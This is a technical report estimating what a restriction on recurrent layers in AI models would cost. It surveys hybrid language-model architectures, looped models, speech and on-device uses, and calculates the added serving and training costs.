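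Alibaba's Qwen team used full attention in Qwen3, released in May 2025. That September it released Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion weights and three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. In February 2026 it brought the same pattern to its main family with Qwen3.5. Every later Qwen release in Tan and colleagues' list keeps the ratio, up to a model with 2.4 trillion weights in August 2026. The team has chosen this design for four generations, while its largest recurrent model grew 30-fold. If its hybrids had a serious weakness like the one MiniMax saw, the team would probably have noticed by now, although it may also have found training methods that compensate for it.

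Qwen's two newest designs differ in the fourth layer. The 2.4-trillion-weight model uses full attention there, while the much smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses the team's own form of sparse attention, so none of its layers attends to the whole text.

Moonshot moved more slowly. It published Kimi Linear, with 48 billion weights, in October 2025, but kept latent attention throughout K2.5. It adopted the recurrent design for its flagship only in July 2026, with K3, which is 58 times the size of Kimi Linear. Raschka describes K3 as essentially a production version of the smaller model. Moonshot concedes in its K3 launch post that Kimi Delta Attention creates new problems for prefix caching, but reports that over 90% of input tokens in coding work now come from the cache.

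In K3.1 Pro, the November update, Moonshot made K3's attention layers sparse but kept all the recurrent layers. According to Kimi's launch post, the model is K3 with much more post-training. The attention layers were the natural place to cut compute, since the amount they needed per token still grew with the length of the text. Replacing 69 recurrent layers in a finished model would have been a far larger job, so Moonshot's decision to keep them is only weak evidence that it would choose them again.

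Nvidia has used Mamba layers since Nemotron-H in April 2025. Nemotron 3 Super has 40 Mamba-2 layers and 8 attention layers, a slightly lower share of attention layers than the smaller Nano. Nvidia also sells the chips these models run on and can write fast kernels for them, an advantage most developers lack.

Ling 2.5 is the most direct counterexample to MiniMax, which had given up almost the same design a few months earlier. It has about a trillion weights, more than twice as many as MiniMax-01, and uses the same recurrent layer in the same proportion, but its attention layers use latent attention.

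Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention with *GLM-5* (2026) to reduce the cost of training and running its models. In August 2026 it released GLM-5.3, which uses sparse attention in every layer, and GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 34 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 11 sparse attention layers. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* calls the Flash model's design a "super hybrid" because both kinds of layer require less computation than full attention. According to Z.ai's documentation, the combination significantly reduces computation.

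GLM-5.3 has the same number of weights as GLM-5.2 and may have been built from it. If so, Z.ai made a new choice of architecture only for Flash, and its use of recurrence in that budget model but not in GLM-5.3 doesn't show that it distrusts recurrence in its best model.

The smaller MiniCPM family has been less consistent. MiniCPM-SALA combined Lightning and sparse attention in February 2026, and MiniCPM5-2B went back to full attention in September.

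### Developers who do without it

None of the DeepSeek releases on Tan and colleagues' list uses recurrent layers. DeepSeek went from latent attention to sparse attention, then to merging and sharing cache entries. Xiaomi started with full attention in MiMo-7B, then moved to sliding windows. Google's main Gemma models have mixed window and full attention layers since Gemma 2. Gemma 2 had equal numbers of each, and Gemma 4 has four or five window layers for each full one. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss alternates window and full attention layers. Sun, whose own window trials had failed, was surprised by the gpt-oss design and advised interested readers to study how gpt-oss and Gemma perform on long texts.

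Full attention in every layer also remains viable. K2-Horizon, with 375 billion weights, uses it, and came out as late as September 2026.

Tan and colleagues examined the architectures of 11 open models with high scores on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis on 22 September 2026. Five, including three from Qwen, have recurrent layers, and six have none. All 11 have some layers that can look up individual tokens. Developers can therefore reach this group with or without recurrence, but the nearly even split doesn't prove that recurrence makes no difference to quality, because the scores also depend on size, training data and much else.

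The table lists the main designs. Dates, sizes and layers come mostly from Tan and colleagues, and the details for Nemotron and Ling from Raschka. The last column is empty where these sources don't give the developer's reason for a design.

| Model | Date | Weights (active per token) | Layers that mix tokens | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With recurrent layers** | | | | |
| MiniMax-01, M1 | Jan, Jun 2025 | 456B (46B) | 7 Lightning Attention : 1 full | Cheaper long texts |
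| Qwen3-Next | Sep 2025 | 80B (3B) | 36 Gated DeltaNet, 12 full | |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Dec 2025 | 30B (3B) | 23 Mamba-2, 6 full | |
| Ling 2.5 | Early 2026 | About 1T | 7 Lightning Attention : 1 latent | Cheaper inference |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 2.8T (104B) | 69 Kimi Delta Attention, 24 latent | Efficient scaling of attention |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Aug 2026 | 2.4T (95B) | 3 Gated DeltaNet : 1 full | |
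| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Aug 2026 | 176B (6B) | 3 Gated DeltaNet : 1 sparse | |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Aug 2026 | 320B (18B) | 34 Kimi Delta Attention, 11 sparse | Less computation |
| **Without recurrent layers** | | | | |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 117B (5B) | Windows and full, alternating | |
| MiniMax-M2 | Oct 2025 | 230B (10B) | 62 full | No cheaper design reliably matched its quality |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 31B | 4 or 5 windows : 1 full | |
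| MiniMax-M3 | Jun 2026 | 428B (23B) | 57 sparse, 3 full | Longer texts for agents |
| GLM-5.3 | Aug 2026 | 744B (40B) | All sparse, with latent entries | Cheaper training and use |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Sep 2026 | 552B (8B in prefill, 16B in decode) | Windows, compressed sparse attention | Smaller caches to store and move |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Sep 2026 | 1.02T (42B) | 60 windows, 10 full | Smaller cache, less attention work |

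### Speed claims from vendors

Developers often announce a new design with a speed-up over an older model. These figures are poor evidence of how much any individual layer contributes, because almost everything else differs between the two models as well.

The Ling team reports that Ling 2.5 has 3.5 times the throughput of Kimi K2 at 32,000 tokens. Both models have about a trillion weights, but Raschka points out that they differ in the number of active weights and in other parts of their architecture, and that the test measures the complete system, including its software. The figure is possible based on memory use, because with latent attention in only one layer out of eight, the cache could be up to eight times smaller than with latent attention in every layer, as in K2. The chart doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from the smaller cache. A model with sliding-window attention in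 place of the Lightning Attention layers would save nearly as much memory, but nobody has timed one against Ling.

Claims for sparse attention have the same problem. MiniMax says M3 is 9 times as fast as M2 in prefill and 15 times as fast in decode at a million tokens, but M2 was not built for texts that long, and M3 has more than twice as many active weights. In their matched comparison, Lai and colleagues found speedups of 14.2 times in prefill and 7.6 times in decode. The product comparison therefore understates the gain in prefill and overstates it in decode.

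According to Moonshot's launch post, K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, meaning how well the model turns computing into ability. That figure includes the effects of Kimi Delta Attention, new connections between layers, sparser experts, and better training methods and data. In Moonshot's matched experiments on smaller models, latent attention needed about 16% more training compute than the hybrid. If that also held for K3, the other changes would account for a gain of about 2.2 times, and developers could still use all of them under a ban on recurrence.

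Z.ai offers subscribers three times the usage quota with GLM-5.3-Flash, partly because the model activates only 18 billion weights per token, compared with 40 billion in GLM-5.2.

### How independent the choices are

Five top open models use recurrence, but they represent fewer than five independent choices in its favour. Three come from one team, and GLM-5.3-Flash uses Moonshot's recurrent layer and DeepSeek's sparse attention. When a laboratory publishes a design with fast code, others can adopt it easily, so a layer may spread because it is available and good enough, even if an untried alternative would work as well.

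Opinion can also shift quickly. In October 2025, *Trouble in LA LA Land* (Scholak, 2025) described reading MiniMax's explanation while working on a team that was "betting big on hybrid architectures", and wondering whether the team was about to waste its computing on a dead end. Within a week, Scholak added an update about Kimi Linear, whose developers had reached the opposite conclusion to MiniMax's.

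MiniMax took up linear attention because a researcher who had spent years on it persuaded the founder to try it. A company without such a person might never have run the experiment. Once a team has built its training and serving software around one design, it has reason to keep that design, which may explain why DeepSeek has stayed with attention and Qwen with Gated DeltaNet. The public record doesn't show that either company trained a full-size model of the other kind on the same data, compared the two, and rejected the alternative.

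Still, choosing the wrong architecture is expensive enough that developers' choices rule out some possibilities. Several competent teams have paid to train models with hundreds of billions or trillions of weights built around recurrent layers, and to write new serving software for them. They would be unlikely to do so repeatedly if the layers had no benefit. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and MiniMax would struggle to compete if models without recurrence were several times as expensive to run at the same quality, so the disadvantage of omitting recurrence must be small enough for good engineering elsewhere to make up for it.

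This reasoning covers only open models, and the strongest models are closed. Moonshot ranked K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall in its own launch post. It reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, between GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A model that uses recurrence can evidently score near the top, but these results don't show whether the rival models use it too.

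Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly keep the architectures of their leading models secret, and Tan and colleagues' list contains no Claude, GPT or Gemini model. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's main Gemma models have no recurrent layers, although Google released a small recurrent hybrid, RecurrentGemma, in 2024. These open models are only weak evidence about the closed ones, because a company has reasons not to give away its best design. Developers of the leading closed models would lose almost nothing now from a ban if those models do without recurrence, but if the models rely on it, the public record omits the companies that would lose the most.

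## Looped models, speech recognition and small devices

The wide rule would also affect developers who never process long documents. It would bar looped models, which reduce the memory needed for weights rather than for the cache, and recurrent networks that process sound or sensor readings. Many of these systems are meant for phones, laptops and smaller devices, which have little memory and usually only one user.

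### How a looped model works

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe a looped model called Huginn. Two layers turn the text into vectors e, a core of four layers then runs many times, and two final layers turn the result into a prediction. Each pass through the core computes

s_i = R(e, s_(i-1))

where R is the core and s_(i-1) is the result of the previous pass. The loop starts from random numbers, and the core receives e again on every pass, which keeps the process stable. The number of passes varied at random during training, with an average of 32, so a user can choose it later. With 32 passes, the model's 8 layers do the work of 132.

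Huginn has 3.5 billion weights and was trained on 800 billion tokens. Extra passes through its core helped most with school mathematics, while scores on simple science questions levelled off sooner. Geiping and colleagues report improvements up to a computing load equivalent to 50 billion weights, which is a measure of computation, not quality. The core has 1.5 billion weights, so 32 passes apply 48 billion, and the rest of the model adds 2 billion.

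Ouro, from ByteDance and several universities, loops its whole stack of layers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights on 7.7 trillion tokens, using four passes per token. Ouro can also stop early on easy tokens. After each pass, a small gate computes a probability λ of stopping, and the loop ends once

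1 − (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2) … (1 − λ_t)

reaches a threshold set by the operator. If the gate gives 0.3 and then 0.5, the total after two passes is 0.65, so a threshold of 0.6 ends the loop there.

The two versions of Ouro matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion weights on most tests. In controlled experiments, looped and unlooped models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, but the looped models were better at combining the facts they had stored.

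### Fewer weights, but rarely less computation

| Looped model | Weights stored | Weights applied per token | Unlooped model it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, small | 1.4B | about 5.6B | 4B, on most tests |
| Ouro, large | 2.6B | about 10.4B | 8B, on most tests |
| Schwethelm and colleagues | 0.41B | about 1B | 0.58B, on text prediction |
| Chen and colleagues (Meta) | 1.3B | 0.9–1.1B | 2.9B (0.6B active), on reasoning only |

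In every row, the looped model stores fewer weights than its counterpart but uses more computation per token. The Ouro rows are the weakest evidence, because the models Ouro matched came from other developers and were trained on different data.

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of what models lose by sharing weights. The study covers 116 small models. Loops replaced separate layers so that models of the same width did the same amount of computation per token. Running a block r times was worth about r^0.46 separate blocks, so four passes were worth about 1.9 separate blocks but required as much computation as four.

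The exponent depends on the design. Better connections between passes raised it to 0.65. Training on only the later passes, a common shortcut that Huginn also uses, lowered it to 0.38. These figures are for general text prediction. The team found no consistent difference between looped and unlooped models on reasoning.

Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, found that looping helps reasoning more than other tasks. They trained two mixture-of-experts models with the same compute. The looped model had less than half as many weights as the other and was trained on half as many tokens. With four passes, it scored 31.5 and 41.5 on two reasoning tests, against 29.8 and 42.9 for the larger model. It did worse on average across 14 tests, scoring 46.7 against 50.2, and on a trivia test, scoring 27 against 40. Each further pass added less, and their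 fitted law has a ceiling that no number of passes can exceed.

**Delay and cache.** A looped model must finish each pass before starting the next, so delay grows with the number of passes. Standard software also stores separate keys and values for every layer in every pass, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026). The larger Ouro model has 48 layers (Wang and Reid, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, 2026), so four passes need as much cache as 192 layers. A looped model therefore needs fewer weights but a larger cache, while a recurrent hybrid mainly shrinks the cache. Geiping and colleagues note that passes can share cache entries, which would make a looped model's cache smaller.

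Loops don't save much memory traffic either. At 16 bits, Huginn's core takes up 3 GB, far more than fits in fast on-chip memory, so the chip normally has to fetch it again for every pass.

*SMELT*, a design from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that loops can save some computation if the rest of the model changes to fit them. One 12-layer model runs its middle 6 layers twice. To offset the extra computation, the designers shortened the model's vectors from 1,280 numbers to 1,056. They then raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288 to restore the lost weights, and adjusted the attention heads to keep the cache about the same size.

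*SMELT* (2026) reports that looped models reached the same loss as unlooped ones with 6.8–18.0% less training compute when work per token, stored weights and cache were closely matched. A developer who gave up this kind of looping would need 7–22% more compute to reach that loss, close to Moonshot's 16% for Kimi Linear. The largest models had 54 billion weights but trained on only about 215 billion tokens, so it is uncertain whether the saving would last in a commercial training run. The saving also seems to depend on being able to add experts. In an earlier study that *SMELT* lists, looped mixture-of-experts models had fewer stored weights than unlooped ones and predicted text less well.

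An unlooped model with more weights can replace a looped one, so the loss from a ban depends on the available memory. Chen and colleagues' law predicts that the best model uses two passes with 3 GB for weights and no loops with 10 GB. For a fixed number of weights and no limit on computing, *Parcae* (2026) found that the best number of passes grows with the training budget. A ban would therefore matter most to developers who have large training budgets but must fit the model on a small device.

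Phones can also stay within their working-memory limit without a looped model. Apple's larger on-device model has 20 billion weights. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) says these are kept in flash storage and only 1 to 4 billion are used at a time.

### Small puzzle solvers

Loops make the largest difference in tiny networks trained on puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025, has 7 million weights. It keeps a draft answer and an internal vector, updates the vector six times, revises the answer once, then repeats the cycle. It solved about 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, where the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. A network with 27 million weights that answered in a single pass solved 21%. On very hard Sudokus, a version of the looped network solved 87% and the single-pass network solved none.

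A ban would make networks of this size nearly useless for such puzzles, but the practical loss would be small. An ordinary search program can solve any Sudoku, and large general models have since beaten these scores on the ARC puzzles.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) points out that a looped model still cannot track an endless series of changes. Each new state has to sit in a higher layer than the one before, so the model eventually runs out of depth, though later than an unlooped one would. Gated DeltaNet's negative-eigenvalue version does not have this limit. The remedies the paper discusses include networks that send information from deep layers back to shallow ones after each token or block of tokens. These networks can't train on a whole text in parallel, the same limitation that pushed developers away from LSTMs. The wide rule would bar such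 networks before anyone knows how useful they could be at scale.

### Speech and other continuous streams

A microphone can produce data indefinitely, and a device has to respond while the sound is still arriving. Recurrent networks suit this because each step needs the same computation and memory after an hour as after a second. With full attention, a recogniser that turns each second of sound into 25 vectors would have 90,000 entries per layer in its cache after an hour.

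In 2019, Google moved speech recognition for the Pixel keyboard from its servers onto the phone. The recogniser was a stack of LSTM layers compressed to 80 MB. But recognising a word rarely requires sound from minutes earlier, and attention limited to the last few seconds, like an LSTM, needs a constant amount of computation per step.

Shi, Wang and colleagues at Facebook compared the two approaches in *Emformer* (2020). Their attention model processes sound in short segments. Each segment attends to the stored keys and values of the sound just before it and to summaries of older segments. With an average delay of 80 milliseconds, the model made 9% fewer word errors than an LSTM of the same size and delay on clear audiobook recordings, and 16% fewer on harder ones. The summaries come from the layer below, so no layer processes its own earlier output, and the wide rule would allow the design.

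Many speech recognisers on phones also contain a small recurrent part that keeps track of the text produced so far. In 2020, Ghodsi and colleagues at Google removed the recurrent layers from this part, so that it used only the most recent word fragment, and accuracy hardly changed. For speech recognition, a ban would therefore require developers to redesign and retrain existing products, with little or no lasting loss of accuracy.

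The loss is harder to judge for speech synthesis. Cartesia sells voices built on state-space models and promotes their short delay, but it made the comparisons with transformers itself. Some attention-based voice models also start speaking quickly, and independent tests of matched models are scarce.

For sensors, how much developers would lose depends on how much past input the network needs. Spotting a wake word takes about a second of sound, and small convolutional networks, which combine a fixed number of recent inputs, do this at least as accurately as recurrent ones of similar size. In forecasting, a recurrent model called TiRex, with 35 million weights, beat much larger attention models in 2025. Amazon's Chronos-2, which uses attention, outperformed it within months, though with more than three times as many weights.

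Recurrence is hardest to replace on very small chips that must keep track of a long history. A sensor that takes 100 readings a second produces 360,000 an hour, more than many microcontrollers can store. A recurrent network can summarise them in a few dozen numbers. Under the wide rule, ordinary software outside the network could still compute running averages and pass them to the network. This would take hardly any memory, but engineers would have to decide in advance what to keep, which a recurrent network can learn from data.

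### Language models on phones and laptops

A device with a single user cannot spread the time spent fetching the weights over a batch of requests. In Apple's laptop tests, the M5 chip produced the first token (prefill) 3.3 to 4.1 times as fast as the M4, but generated the rest (decode) only about 1.2 times as fast.

Recurrence helps little in a short chat. Qwen3.8-27B, which has 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers, generated 15.7 tokens per second with 8-bit weights on a Mac with an M4 Max chip, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8-27B*. Each token requires reading 28 GB of weights, so the chip was reading about 440 GB per second, which is most of its memory bandwidth. The prompt had only 64 tokens, so the cache was negligible.

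The previous version, Qwen3.6-27B, has the same architecture. In *Qwen3.6-27B on an M1 Max*, jeanfbrito ran it on an older laptop with 4-bit weights, which take up 16 GB, and measured about 10 tokens per second. Changing the precision of the cache barely changed the speed in these short tests. The post gives the cache size as 32 KB per token at 16 bits, but that figure counts the numbers stored. At two bytes each, they take up 65 KB.

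The byte count for longer texts can be calculated from these dimensions as before. The table assumes 16 GB of weights, a 16-bit cache and recurrent heads the same size as those in Qwen3.5-4B. The other two designs replace the 48 recurrent layers.

| Text length | Recurrent hybrid | Full attention in all 64 layers | 128-token windows in 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8K tokens | 16.7 GB per token | 18.1 GB | 16.6 GB |
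| 32K tokens | 18.3 GB | 24.6 GB | 18.2 GB |
| 128K tokens | 24.7 GB | 50.4 GB | 24.6 GB |

Recurrence would make generation at most 9% faster than full attention at 8K tokens and twice as fast at 128K, but no faster than windowed attention. Memory capacity may matter more than speed. If a 32 GB laptop had 12 GB left for the cache, the hybrid or windowed version could hold about 183,000 tokens and the full-attention version about 46,000.

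Recurrence helps at shorter context lengths in mixture-of-experts models, which read only a small part of their weights for each token. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which activates 3 billion weights, slowed from 72 tokens per second to 57 at 32K tokens of context in RigBase's *Apple M6 12-core 32GB (oMLX, MLX 4-bit, 8-bit KV)* (2026), a listing in a database of users' tests. Qwen's hybrids have three recurrent layers for every attention layer, so with attention in every layer the added delay would be about four times as large, and speed would fall to roughly 35 tokens per second. The hybrid is therefore about 1.6 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times for the 27B model at the same length.

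**Reading a long prompt** takes longer on a laptop than on a server. *One model, two accelerators* (ANEMLL, November 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B on an M6 Mac reads 685 tokens per second with an 8K-token prompt and 389 with a 96K-token prompt. With the longer prompt, the user waits about four minutes for the first token. Based on the number of operations, an all-attention version would take 1.8 times as long. The measured slowdown between the two lengths suggests a factor closer to 2.4, because attention runs less efficiently than the rest of the model. These factors would put the wait at seven to ten minutes. Windowed attention would also avoid most of this increase.

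**Speculative decoding** is especially useful on a laptop, where reading the weights takes most of the time, but recurrence can limit the speed-up. The Core AI conversion of Qwen3.8-27B leaves out the draft model because checking tokens in the recurrent layers limited the speed-up to about 1.2–1.3 times on that software. If speculation made an attention model 1.5 times faster, that model would be faster in short chats despite its larger cache. Methods such as ReplaySSM may narrow this gap once developers adapt them to Apple's chips.

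### Recurrent layers or short convolutions

Some efficient small models are recurrent, while others use only attention. Qwen3.5-0.8B, in which 18 of the 24 layers are recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers, is available in a version for iPhones and Macs, according to Hugging Face's *Model Card for Qwen3.5-0.8B (Core ML, Apple Neural Engine)*. IBM's Granite 4.0 H models are also mostly recurrent, with 36 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers. IBM says that they can need over 70% less memory than conventional models when handling long texts and several sessions at once. It also publishes Granite 4.0 Micro, an attention-only model of about 3 billion weights, alongside a recurrent model of similar size, partly because some software does not run Mamba-2 well. If recurrent models were banned, IBM's customers could still use Granite 4.0 Micro, but it would need a larger cache.

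Liquid AI's LFM2 models for phones and laptops have no recurrent layers, although the company is named after a type of recurrent network. The 1.2-billion-weight version has 10 convolution layers and 6 attention layers. Each convolution combines a token with the two before it and never processes its own earlier output, so both the narrow and the wide rule would allow it. The company reports that LFM2 models run up to twice as fast as similar-sized models on ordinary processors.

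Liquid AI chose this design after testing candidates on the devices themselves. Once a model had a few attention layers, adding state-space or linear-attention layers did not improve quality within the same limits on delay and memory. The company has an interest in promoting its own design, but it would also have had reason to keep recurrence if recurrence had helped. For small models and everyday text lengths, the replacement may therefore work about as well as recurrence.

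Memory has become more expensive in 2026 because AI data centres take so much of the supply. Manufacturers of phones and laptops will find it harder to add memory for a language model, so looped models, which need fewer weights, and designs with a small cache become more valuable. Sparse attention that keeps the whole cache in memory becomes less attractive. The shortage is not a reason to choose recurrent layers over windowed attention or short convolutions, which save as much memory.

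## An estimate of what a restriction would cost

No published estimate of the cost of restricting recurrence appears to exist. The closest writing concerns ethics. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, for example, lists "certain kinds of recurrent processing" among the features that might give future AI systems moral standing. A rough estimate in dollars is still possible. For running models, it is the product of three numbers:

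annual cost = inference spending × share served by recurrent models × proportional increase in cost

The third number is the hardest to pin down, because it depends on what developers would use instead.

### The increase in serving cost

A server running a full-attention model spends part of its time on the history, meaning the earlier tokens it has to reread or compare. It spends the rest on work that doesn't depend on the history, such as fetching the weights. Let h be the history's share of the time. A recurrent hybrid cuts that part by a factor k, and the design that replaces the hybrid cuts it by a factor m. If full attention takes one unit of time, the hybrid takes (1 − h) + h/k and the replacement takes (1 − h) + h/m, so switching raises the cost by

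increase = ((1 − h) + h/m) / ((1 − h) + h/k) − 1

The following cases are illustrations, not measurements. They use h = 0.6 and k = 4, values typical of hybrids that keep one attention layer in four. With these values, the hybrid takes 0.55 units of time.

| Replacement | m | Time | Compared with the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 1 | 1.00 | 82% more |
| Full attention in a third of the layers, short windows in the rest | 3 | 0.60 | 9% more |
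| Short windows exactly where the recurrent layers were | 4 | 0.55 | no change |
| Sparse attention in every layer | 6.4 | 0.49 | 10% less |

The value 6.4 is an estimate for MiniMax's sparse attention at 64K tokens, based on the amount of data it reads. A developer who raises m from 1 to just 3 avoids nearly nine tenths of the penalty.

The last row understates the replacement's relative cost, because hybrids can use sparse attention too, as Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3-Flash already do. If sparse attention cut the work of a hybrid's remaining attention layers by the same factor of 6.4, k would rise to about 26, and the all-sparse replacement would cost 17% more than the hybrid instead of 10% less. A developer could match the new hybrid by combining sparse attention with short windows, provided the windows did not make the model worse.

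Hybrids also lose some speed when they save checkpoints of the recurrent state for later requests to reuse, which the formula leaves out. In tests on AMD's serving software described in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), saving a checkpoint every time cut throughput by 17.5% when no later request used it, and spacing the checkpoints out avoided the loss. If checkpoints made a hybrid 5% slower, the 9% penalty in the second row would fall to 4%. The choice of what to store matters for windows too. On the same software, a server running DeepSeek V4 reused 5.6% of stored text before engineers changed which window entries it kept, and 96% afterwards.

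### How the increase depends on text length

The value of h can be worked out from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which models the cost of serving Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 has latent attention in every layer, so it resembles what Moonshot might build if it could not use recurrence. Its weights take up 500 GB at 4 bits each, and its cache grows by about 35 KB per token. The modeled hardware is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips.

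Suppose 256 users share the rack. At each decoding step, the rack reads the weights once, plus about 9 MB of cache across all 256 users for every token of text each user has. With 86,200 tokens per user, the cache comes to 775 GB, or 61% of all the data read.

Real systems are less efficient. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs and found that the chips used only about 30% of their memory bandwidth and that each step had a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds. The delay would be about the same for any design, so it lowers h to 36%. In the table, the first figure in each range includes these inefficiencies and the second does not. The hybrid again has k = 4.

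| Text per user | h | Switch to full attention (m = 1) | Switch to m = 3 | Switch to m = 6.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 tokens | 2–6% | 2–5% more | under 1% more | under 1% less |
| 8,000 tokens | 5–13% | 4–10% more | about 1% more | about 1% less |
| 25,000 tokens | 14–31% | 12–30% more | 1–3% more | 1–4% less |
| 86,200 tokens | 36–61% | 37–84% more | 4–9% more | 5–10% less |
| 142,000 tokens | 48–72% | 57–117% more | 6–13% more | 7–15% less |

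These figures cover only decode, but the same model gives a rough check for prefill. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Capacity falls 40-fold when prompts get 16 times longer, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. If one part of the processing time grows in proportion to prompt length and the rest grows with its square, the quadratic part is about 10% of the total at 8,000 tokens and 64% at 128,000, which is close to the figures from counting bytes.

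### How long real prompts are

A year ago, typical prompts were so short that recurrence made little difference. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to hundreds of models, and found that the average prompt was about 6,000 tokens long.

Software agents send much longer requests than people do, because they resend their whole history at every step. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), the average request in October 2026 carried 86,200 tokens if it came from an agent and about 3,500 if it came from a person. In November, agents made only 21% of requests but sent 79% of all tokens, up from 19% of tokens in December 2025.

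Coding agents may use even longer texts. Quilici and colleagues recorded their own firm's coding sessions and found a median prompt of 142,000 tokens and a median answer of 444. These were unusually heavy users, but a value of h around 0.6, which would have been extreme for the chatbots of 2025, is now realistic for agents.

Token prices are consistent with this estimate. OpenRouter reports that, compared with a cached input token, customers pay nearly 8 times as much for a new input token and 28 times as much for an output token. In an average agent request, about 99% of the tokens are input. Cached history makes up 58% of the bill if 95% of that input comes from the cache, and 45% if 90% does. Prices include profit and may not follow costs closely, so this is a check on h, not a measurement of it.

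The cost increase for the whole market is the average of the increases for agents and people, weighted by what each group spends. Agents account for 54% of spending on OpenRouter. If the other 46% is spent on texts of about 3,500 tokens, switching to full attention would raise overall serving costs by 21–47%, and switching to a design with m = 3 would raise them by 2–5%.

### Spending and the share of recurrent models

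**Inference spending.** Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion. Both figures include training and research. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on training compute, according to Epoch AI, so inference took 40% of the total. At that share, the two companies together now spend about $36 billion a year on inference.

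An estimate based on revenue is higher. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the two companies had combined revenue of $105 billion a year as of August. Anthropic's inference bill in 2025 was about 60% of its revenue. At that percentage, the two companies would now be spending $63 billion a year on inference, although the percentage has probably fallen.

Spending by the rest of the world is harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that share costs $50 billion a year, the world spends $330–500 billion a year on AI compute, and 40% of that is $130–200 billion. This is probably too high for language models, since OpenAI's share has been growing and much AI compute is used for other things, such as choosing advertisements. Reasonable low, middle and high values are $40 billion, $80 billion and $150 billion.

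Recurrent models processed somewhere between 6% and 62% of tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November, based on the counts in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). GLM-5.3-Flash, the only one of the top four models known to be recurrent, processed 12.2 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens, or 6%. Its share in early October was 7%, based on the counts in Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026). Two versions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has no recurrent layers, processed 38% of the November total. The recurrent share depends on how much of the remaining 56% was processed by recurrent models.

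The share of spending that goes to hybrids is much smaller. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handle about three quarters of the tokens on OpenRouter but account for little more than a quarter of the spending. GLM-5.3-Flash has about 8% of the open-weight tokens, so at average open-weight prices it accounts for about 2% of all spending. If every open-weight token outside DeepSeek's two models ran on a hybrid, the share would be about 13%. A middle value of 5% allows for the Qwen and Kimi models, but it is a judgement. The estimate also leaves out the Chinese companies' own sales because, as Yicai Global warns, OpenRouter's data cover only the traffic that passes through it.

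The results for serving under the narrow rule are as follows.

| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference spending per year | $40bn | $80bn | $150bn | Epoch AI for the two ends, judgement for the middle |
| Share on recurrent models | 2% | 5% | 13% | OpenRouter and Yicai Global, judgement for the middle |
| Spending affected | $0.8bn | $4bn | $19.5bn | Product of the rows above |
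| Increase in serving cost | 0% | 5% | 47% | m = 4, 3 and 1 |
| Extra serving cost per year | none | $0.2bn | $9.2bn | Product of the two rows above |

The high case combines three pessimistic inputs and is unlikely to last. For it to last, companies would have to keep paying billions of dollars for full attention while competitors used windowed or sparse attention. Something like it could happen for a few months after a sudden ban, or longer if the cheaper designs turned out to be much worse at long tasks.

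A bigger uncertainty is whether the closed models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are recurrent. The table counts them as non-recurrent. Each tenth of the middle case's $80 billion that runs on undisclosed hybrids would add $0.4 billion to the annual cost with m = 3, or $3.8 billion with full attention.

### Training, energy and research

A restriction could raise the cost of training more than the cost of serving. Without recurrence, reaching the same loss took about 16% more training in Moonshot's experiments and 54% more in the Olmo comparison. Developers would have to either pay for this extra training or accept a weaker model, so an estimate that included both would count the same cost twice.

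For every dollar Anthropic spent on inference in 2025, it spent about $1.50 on training and research compute. If the makers of recurrent models spend in the same ratio, they would spend about $6 billion on training and research alongside the $4 billion of affected inference in the middle case. A 16% increase in that training and research spending would cost roughly $1 billion a year. In the high case, a 54% increase would cost $16 billion. In the low case, which follows Qiao and colleagues' results, there would be no added cost.

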